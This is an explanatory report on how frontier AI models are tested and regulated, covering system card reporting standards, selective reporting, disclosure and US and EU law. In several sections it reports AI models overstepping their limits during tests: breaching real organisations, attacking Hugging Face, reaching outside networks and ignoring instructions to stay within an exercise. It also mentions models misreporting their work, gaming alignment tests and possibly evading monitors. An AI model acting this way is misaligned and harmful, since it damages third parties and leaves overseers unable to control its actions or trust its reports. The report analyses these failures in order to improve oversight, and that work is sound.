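A public response doesn't prove that a model is safe either. OpenAI's announced repair of the GPT-5.5 jailbreak might satisfy the study's definition, but the most important question is whether the repair worked, and AISI could not check that before release.

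The researchers documented some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make developers respond more consistently. Requiring developers to reply would be especially useful, because people could then learn something about a company from its silence.

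### When the test itself does harm

In 2026, some tests led to the harm they were supposed to help prevent. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and other OpenAI models. According to Fortune (2026), an unreleased model that OpenAI has not publicly named also played a key role, and the company has since deactivated it. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the attack involved more than 1,000 AI agents.

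On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In the same month, models in one of UK AISI's hacking challenges took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Two rival companies and a government institute each failed to contain a test, so one careless team can't fully explain the failures.

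A score on a hacking test shows how many of the set problems a model solves, but does not predict whether the model will leave the exercise to solve them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the test setting. A test of one agent may also reveal little about what a thousand will do together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results vary for many more reasons when researchers test whole systems or groups of agents instead of a single model.

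Capability tests are hard to contain because, to see what a model can do, testers may turn off its filters or remove its refusals, leaving it with fewer restraints than it will ever have with customers. Based on tests it ran after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI believes the attack would have been prevented by the safeguards on its public products at the time, which the models were running without. When testers remove safeguards, the test environment has to prevent the harm those safeguards would have stopped.

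Testers need to decide whether a test is safe to run, much as they decide whether a model is safe to release. They can begin with the model cut off from outside networks and give it more tools only as the results justify it. A written instruction to stay within the exercise is not enough, since UK AISI's simulation showed that a model may ignore one. Testers can simulate the internet for tasks that need it, as AISI did. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, but it is worth doing to keep a capable hacking model away from other people's computers.

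Monitors help only if a person or an automated system acts on their alerts quickly. On 20 September, a different OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot during training, although it was meant to work offline. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later. An automated stop would have removed most of that delay, but it would also interrupt some harmless runs. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to Bloomberg, it resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access.

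Testers should also try to break the containment before they trust it with a dangerous model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in March 2026 METR examined the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Outside evaluators need the same precautions in their own laboratories. OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to the organisations testing Astra, but small nonprofits may struggle to pay for them. These nonprofits could run the riskiest tests on the developer's secured systems, though this would give the developer more control over their work.

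Strict isolation becomes more important as monitoring gets less reliable, because keeping a model on a computer with no outside connection doesn't depend on anyone noticing what the model plans to do.

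## What a system card reveals and leaves out

Most people outside a company can judge how well it tested a model only from the system card, and even a long card can omit important results. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 ran to about 150 pages, yet thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.5*, complained that it described several tests without giving the results. thezvi made the same complaint about Google's much shorter card for Gemini 3 Pro. A more useful check than length is to pick one important test and see whether the developer published enough for an outsider to interpret the score.

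### Questions to ask about a test

| Question | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| Which harm does the test stand for? | The kind of attacker, the step where the model might help, and a sample task |
| Which checkpoint did the developer test? | The exact version, and any difference from the released one |
| Which safeguards were on? | The state of refusals and filters, and how the testers scored a refusal |
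| How hard did the testers try? | Prompts, tools, computing budget and any extra training |
| How many runs did they do? | The number of tasks and attempts, with a confidence interval |
| How well do people do? | Who the people were, their score, and whether they took the same test |
| What result would have counted as dangerous? | A score, or a combination of scores, that the developer chose beforehand |
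| Who checked the result? | What the checkers saw or repeated, who paid them, and who could edit their text |

A short description of a trial can cover the harm tested, the state of the model's safeguards, the comparison made, the grading and the group sizes. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) does this in a few lines for a biological trial from one of Anthropic's 2025 system cards. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and the other could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Each group had only 8 to 10 people, so one unusually able participant could shift the result.

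Readers may not be able to tell from a model's name which safeguards it has. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so a low biology score for Fable might reflect those safeguards and not the model's ability.

Readers can also easily assume that an outside check covered more than it did. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR among the outside evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and used five tasks to study whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not assess the model's alignment, and its study does not verify the biology results either.

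METR drafted its summary for the system card, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic writes that external testing was consistent with its conclusion about the model's AI research abilities. But METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. The two statements are compatible, but a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that METR had confirmed Anthropic's judgement about the threshold.

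### STREAM, a standard for biology and chemistry tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turned questions like these into a reporting standard. They consulted 23 experts, including some from leading AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test relates to, the test's construction and marking, elicitation, the model's performance, the comparison with people, and the interpretation of the results. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, but does not fully cover expert red-teaming or trials with human participants.

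A card earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. To earn half a point for a sample question, for instance, the developer must print one question with an answer, and may black out the dangerous parts. To earn the full point, the developer must also explain whether the question is typical of the test.

The criterion on dangerous results is more demanding. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer states beforehand that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, because answering such questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger and call for more tests. Readers need both statements to know that a score of 55% is reassuring and that 65% leaves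 the question open.

A system card gets credit only for information it contains. If the creators of a test published experts' scores in their own paper, the card gets no credit for those scores unless the developer repeats them. This is strict, but few readers will look up a separate paper for every test. A developer may leave out sensitive details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government institute, and prints that body's statement about them.

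STREAM grades only how well developers report their tests. A developer could run a weak test, describe it fully and get a perfect score, so a high score is no evidence that a model is safe. It does mean that outsiders have the information they need to recognize a weak test.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard's 23 criteria to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Sixteen criteria were at least partly met by at least one card for at least one test, and eight of those were fully met. Reports of individual tests met far fewer. In o3's card, the report of one test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and the report of another at least partly met 8 of 22.

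No card even partly met any of the other seven criteria. None printed a sample question, described the elicitation in enough detail, or specified what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. They sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before finishing. The scores show which details even the more open developers left out, but they may not describe current cards, because the cards assessed are now old and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

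### Reading one virology score

One result in o3's system card shows how much such a detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to find what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. The equal scores seem to show that o3 was no better than o1 at practical virology. The table applies some of the questions to this result, using the findings of Reed and colleagues.

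| Question | Mark | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Which harm does the test stand for? | Partly reported | The skill that the test measures, but no sample question |
| What form did the questions take? | Reported | Multiple choice, with one answer to select |
| How hard did the testers try? | Partly reported | A warning that tests show only a lower bound on ability, but too little detail for STREAM's minimum |
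| How certain is the score? | Absent | No labelled confidence interval for this test |
| How well do people do? | Reported | A human baseline score |
| What result would have counted as dangerous? | Absent | No account of the evidence that would have changed the conclusion |

The form of the questions mattered most. SecureBio recommends a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer. When it ran both models on that version, o3 did better, scoring 44% to o1's 35%. The models may have tied at 59% on the easier version because it could no longer distinguish between them.

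OpenAI disclosed the format, and it could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the card. But it did not explain that the easier format might hide a difference between models, and most readers would need specialist knowledge to work that out. In the same card, OpenAI clearly explained how it had changed a different test, on laboratory protocols, from multiple choice to open-ended answers.

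A human baseline needs the same care. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not whether the model had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, the experts took a harder version of the virology test than Gemini did, which biased that comparison in the model's favor.

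Leaving out a sample question is a bigger problem when a test is private. In the card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported a set of 33 questions about biological weapons and "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Without a sample, a reader can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a difficult procedure, and success at planning would be much more worrying. Anthropic published a threshold for each of its tests but did not state what combination of results would have changed its overall judgement.

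### From several tests to one conclusion

How a developer combined its test results is harder to report than a single score, because combining them involves judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gives the company's conclusion about biological and chemical weapons in one paragraph of its executive summary. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for helping to make known weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel ones.

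The questions can be put to that paragraph too:

- **Harm: reported.** Anthropic separates known weapons from novel ones.
- **Safeguards at release: reported.** Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological protections as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.
- **Comparison: partly reported.** Anthropic compares the model with Mythos 5.1 and finds only modest differences, but gives no human score.
- **Dangerous result: partly reported.** Anthropic had considered certain weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 disqualifying for CB-2, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several of them. The paragraph does not name them.
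- **Checkpoint, elicitation, number of runs and outside checks: absent from the paragraph.** A reader has to look for these in the body of the card, test by test.

The gaps in this summary limit what a reader can conclude from it, though they are no criticism of the tests, since no summary can include everything. "Several" weaknesses is not all of them, and whether the model improved on the others could matter a great deal. The conclusion also depends on Anthropic having judged Mythos 5.1 correctly three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly argues that the model was not more capable overall than Fable 5. Such comparisons save effort and are often reasonable. But if the company underestimated the first model in a chain, it will probably underestimate later models compared with it, so a careful reader would go back to the last model that the company assessed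 without relying on such a comparison.

### Audit cards and Evaluation Cards

STREAM deals mainly with what happened in a test, while *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the circumstances around it. The paper proposes a card that would record who the evaluators were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The evaluators would also have to justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings. All this could go into an existing system card.

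Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what was evaluated, 1.15 for how it was evaluated, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and payment. Only seven reports gave any information about access and only three gave any about selection and payment, all of it minimal.

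Some of the reports came from METR, Apollo Research and AISI, and all of those scored zero on selection and payment. These outside evaluators were no more open than developers about a matter that affects their independence. That has changed in at least some cases. METR's summary for Opus 5.5 begins with a note on payment and on Anthropic's right to edit. As with STREAM, the scores measure openness, not quality. A report could earn full marks for review if its evaluators said that nobody had reviewed their work and explained why.

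Both proposals depend on busy people filling in forms. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead presents software that collects published results and flags what is missing. It checks whether a reader could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. It also traces each score to its exact origin. For example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of one version of that benchmark.

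Reuel and colleagues applied the software to more than 101,000 results for 5,816 models, covering AI benchmarks in general as well as safety tests. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of the results. Where a developer and an outsider both reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. The typical benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the researchers looked for. Some of the missing information may be in places the software doesn't search, so these figures probably overstate how much developers and evaluators left unrecorded.

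For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Many of these differences may come from different prompts or settings rather than mistakes. Even so, when a score comes from a single source, another competent tester might well have got a different one.

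### Why a detail is missing

Publishing some details would help an attacker. A full sample question about modifying a virus could teach something dangerous, and a precise account of how testers drew out a model's abilities could help a criminal draw them out too. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test.

Other details are valuable to competitors. A developer that has found a better way to get a model to do long, difficult work may not want to explain it. Reed and colleagues suggest this may be why the cards included so little about elicitation.

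Lawyers may prefer vague wording because a regulator or court could later hold a precise safety claim against the company. This motive is plausible but hard to document, since legal advice is usually confidential.

A system card may omit details because the developer never ran the test or recruited any experts, perhaps for lack of time. Reed and colleagues also raise the more innocent possibility that developers did not think to include some details.

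Finally, a developer may leave out a result because it looks bad, which can mislead readers even if every published result is accurate. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one version of a test, and the developer tries five versions. If the results are independent, there is a 67% chance that the model will look safe on at least one version, and the developer can publish only that result. A reader who saw all five would probably conclude that the model is dangerous.

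McCaslin and colleagues list subtler methods that earlier researchers described. A company can publish results only for the model with its safeguards on, which makes the model look less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. In ordinary performance tests, companies have tried several variants of a model on the same benchmark or compared a new model with rivals' outdated scores. McCaslin and colleagues also note that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. The case shows that commercial pressure can distort safety evidence, but not that any AI company has done the same.

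Developers publish some unflattering results. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic reports that the model, working as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, refused malicious requests less often than any other model it evaluated. Including this result suggests that Anthropic was not determined to hide bad news, but it doesn't rule out selective reporting elsewhere in the card.

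An omission from a system card does not by itself show why the developer left something out. If a card contains no result from a helpful-only version, the developer may have withheld a dangerous finding to protect the public, withheld an embarrassing one to protect itself, or never built that version. Asking who could exploit the missing detail can sometimes rule out an explanation. Confidence intervals, the number of runs and the qualifications of the human experts are almost useless to an attacker and of little use to a competitor. Security is therefore a weak justification for omitting them, although haste or a poorly designed test could still explain the omission. Asking who could exploit the detail helps less with elicitation methods, because the public, the company's rivals and its critics all have a real interest in them.

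### What would help

The easiest remedy is for developers to state what a system card leaves out. A developer could write that it ran six biology tests and withheld the results of two because they would reveal a dangerous technique. Readers would then know that the two tests exist, and an employee or outside evaluator could expose the developer if its explanation were false. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes a section on redaction scope and transparency, and system cards would benefit from one too.

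Registering tests in advance deals more directly with selective reporting. Before testing begins, the developer gives an independent body a list of the planned tests and the results that would change the developer's conclusions. If the system card later omits a planned test, the gap is visible. Social scientists already register studies this way. Testers could still add a test when something surprises them, as long as the card separates planned tests from later ones.

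A registered threshold is more contentious, because developers increasingly weigh many kinds of evidence together. Reed and colleagues accept that this weighing is hard to specify in advance. They propose that developers publish an indicative set of results that would signal a substantially higher risk, and revise it as they learn more. The developer would keep its discretion but would have to explain a change of mind. Registration doesn't ensure that the tests are well chosen, since a company could plan only easy tests and report all of them honestly.

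For dangerous or commercially sensitive material, the developer can give a fuller version to a government institute or an outside evaluator. Under STREAM, that body would confirm in the card that it had seen the withheld information. For example, it could attest that the testers followed good practice in elicitation, without disclosing their methods. The value of such a statement depends on the reviewer's skill, time and freedom to object. A statement from a body that had two days and needed the developer's permission to publish would add little. The card should therefore give the terms of the review, the information that Staufer and colleagues found missing most often.

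These remedies work best together. Registration shows that a result is missing, the developer's statement gives a reason, and a reviewer with the fuller version can judge whether that reason is true. A legal duty to report would make it harder for a company to choose only the parts it likes.

### How much of the evidence should be public

When a review is confidential, the public still has to trust the reviewer. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that such trust is not enough when the risk is humans losing control of AI. She thinks it is too early to speak of "verifying" or "auditing" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to prove or disprove and researchers have no settled method of measuring the risk. For instance, a model may do well on an alignment test because its training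 taught it to game such tests.

Cotra wants investigators to work more like scientists, producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

She expects three benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they now learn about mostly through public documents because sharing details privately is legally and socially difficult. Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain than employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Outsiders could also tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one, which is very hard when both publish only a verdict.

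Cotra accepts that full openness is impossible, because companies will redact some intellectual property and evaluators have limited time. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but did not include the prompts or the code. She believes a careful reader could still interpret the evidence about as well as she could.

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) discusses how to make outsiders' new access to AI companies produce useful results. The distinction between access and evidence applies to METR's later assessment of Anthropic, in which the evaluators saw far more than they could publish.

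The case for confidentiality is strongest in biology, where one published method could help someone do irreversible harm. McCaslin and colleagues want more disclosure, but they accept this and removed or changed criteria that experts considered too sensitive. Developers also argue that publishing some evidence would speed up their rivals. This conflicts with the first benefit Cotra names, which is that competitors can learn from one another.

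Companies can share safety methods without sharing everything, so disclosure conflicts less with commercial secrecy than it may seem. Describing how a company checks its agents' work would mainly help rivals supervise their own agents, while describing what made its training more efficient would mainly help them develop models faster. But a description of a monitoring system might show an attacker, or a future model trained on it, how to avoid detection. A developer could then publish how often the monitor fails and share its exact weaknesses only with reviewers.

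Confidentiality can make a company more willing to show evaluators its records, and employees might write less down if every document had to be publishable. These are good reasons to let evaluators read more than they can publish, but they only weakly justify withholding basic facts about a test that the company cites as evidence of safety. A developer that publishes a reassuring score should also publish the number of runs, how the model compared with people, and what result would have worried the developer. Those details carry little risk, and the score means little without them.

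## What laws and government agreements require

California has required large developers to publish safety information with each new frontier model since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Fewer laws require the tests themselves. The European Union has one, while the US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. The table compares the main rules and agreements.

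| Instrument | Whom it covers | Testing or disclosure | Outsiders | Who sees the result | When it applies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Testing | The Commission can run its own evaluation | The EU's AI Office | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
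| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | Testing, with a report on each model | Required, with two exceptions | The AI Office; sometimes a summary for the public | Since August 2025 | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties for those above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure, and following their own framework | Optional, but developers must disclose their role | The public; a state office for internal use | Since January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
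| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Disclosure | Optional | The public and the state | From January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Government testing of hacking ability | Federal agencies | Agencies, which may share it with developers | Signed June 2026 | None |
| Commerce Department agreements | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI | Government testing | The department's testing centre | The centre and the developer | First two since August 2024; the others since May 2026 | None known |
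| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | Internal controls and audits | An auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | Signed September 2026 | None |

### The European duty to test

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, attack them to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

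The Act doesn't specify how many test runs or how much elicitation is enough. The code of practice gives more detail, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Meta chose not to sign in July 2025. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in another way.

Signatories give a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The report covers the tests, their results and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. Only a few dozen organisations work in the field, so developers may be able to use the second exception often.

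The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information. The AI Office might therefore know how many runs a developer did and what result would have worried the developer, when readers of the system card don't.

Developers don't need the AI Office's approval to launch a model. But the Commission can investigate a model by demanding access and appointing independent experts to evaluate it, if the developer's documents are insufficient or the Commission suspects a systemic risk. This is the strongest power among the instruments in the table to impose an outside test on an unwilling company.

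### State laws

California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety and testing obligations on developers of large models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and set up a working group, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A year later the state enacted SB 53, which the law firm calls the first US law to regulate frontier developers.

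Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet that last requirement by saying so.

SB 53 does not require any particular test, but a company violates the law if it skips a test it promised in its framework. This gives legal force to documents such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A company can still limit its obligations by promising little, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

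The law also requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries cover models that may never have a system card because the company never releases them.

After amendments in 2026, New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

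Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit is better suited to checking a company's procedures than to testing each model before launch. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart, so an annual auditor would often examine a model only after its release. The auditor could still check whether the company had run the tests it reported.

Senator Jerry McNerney introduced another California bill, SB 813, in 2025. As introduced, it would encourage outside review without requiring it. The state would approve private bodies to certify AI models, and certification would give a developer some protection against lawsuits over injuries. These bodies might compete for clients by being lenient, so a lot would depend on whether the state was willing to withdraw its approval.

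### The executive order and the Commerce agreements

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It requires agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which they choose together with the government.

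The 30 days are a maximum, and participation is voluntary. The order states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. It bases the designation on hacking ability alone, so the ability to help someone make a biological virus would not qualify a model.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. The criteria are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether the arrangement has left such gaps. The White House announced in August that the framework was complete but would not describe it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that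 only participating companies would receive the details.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction could leave weaknesses undetected, since UK AISI found some in OpenAI's models that the company's own tests had missed.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers frequently gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports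 that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to suit the administration's priorities, and that the centre had no permanent legal standing.

The original agreements did not provide for public reporting. The centre published some results but has stopped, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has no permanent leader, and two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings, while others hope for more influence and money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart.

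### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and give a committee of independent directors responsibility for the whole process.

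Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), an outside assessor checks whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This is a narrower question than whether a model is dangerous, and a company could pass with weak controls that work as it intended. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method.

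The signatories acknowledge that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that even without a new law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might be able to punish a company that breaks its public promises. A specific promise, such as to hire an auditor, would be easier to enforce than a vague one, such as to have robust controls.

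### Whether the government approves releases in practice

No federal law requires developers to get approval before releasing a model, but in June 2026 the government twice intervened in who could use one.

The first intervention came ten days after the executive order, when the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible jailbreak of Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

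The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June in a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026). Anthropic restored global access to Fable (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

Fable was already public, so this was not approval before release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. An essay in the Harvard Law Review expresses doubt that export-control law fits the case.

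On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the federal government had vetted. It did so under pressure from the administration, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In effect, the government controlled the models' first release without publishing any criteria.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the two cases amount to an involuntary preapproval system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the August framework is voluntary in name only. "Licensing" may overstate what happened to GPT-5.6, because there is no sign that OpenAI was legally bound to agree. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose access to two models, so it had good reason to treat a request as an order.

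Google said in the autumn that it was voluntarily giving the government early access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). That shows the government testing the model before a wide release, but not that Google needed permission to release it.

Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit system that no statute authorized. But a company would have to be willing to sue a government that can make its business difficult in other ways.

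### Enforcement

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, bringing claims under the state's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety and knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

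OpenAI disclosed the attack, and the complaint says the company also told the state that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The claims that OpenAI deceived people, broke the law and created a public nuisance remain allegations, and no court had ruled on them when the state filed the case.

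In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri says California's suit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He points to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. These steps might persuade a court that an order is unnecessary now, but they don't settle whether the earlier testing was lawful.

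California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The state could argue for a much higher count, but its other demands probably matter more. It wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from unlawful conduct.

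The suit concerns harm that OpenAI's models caused during testing, not a failure to test. If the state wins, developers will have a stronger reason to contain their tests. They might also run fewer risky tests, unless another rule requires those tests.

An official at the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation does not mean that any of them broke the law.

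### The case for and against mandatory outside testing

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues that voluntary testing can't replace government oversight of national security risks. He says private evaluators lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's work, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A legal duty to test would also apply to every covered developer, so a careful company would not lose customers to a rival that skipped testing.

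On 10 November, Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before releasing them or after substantially modifying them, along with information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers could generally release a model only if they carried out the agency's recommendations.

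Thirty days is several times as long as SecureBio or Apollo Research had with Astra. But the bill focuses on whether a model could help attackers, so its tests might not catch the faults that made OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, such as going beyond its instructions and misreporting its work. The bill also lets a developer go ahead with release if the government misses its deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an agency had too few staff to finish on time.

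The James Madison Institute opposes mandatory review because it believes any "regulatory choke point" will eventually become a political tool. It considers voluntary testing by the Commerce Department sufficient, since the government can still identify threats and coordinate a response before release. The action against Fable gives the concern about political use some weight, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. But the administration acted without a licensing law. A statute with published criteria, deadlines and a right to appeal could restrict officials more than the present arrangement.

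The Cato Institute prefers audits by firms that developers choose themselves, because fixed government rules could become outdated and hold back innovation. This flexibility is valuable while testing methods are changing quickly. But a developer that chooses its auditor can also avoid a strict one, a problem outside evaluators already face.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the executive order has the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, although adding them would take more time and resources.

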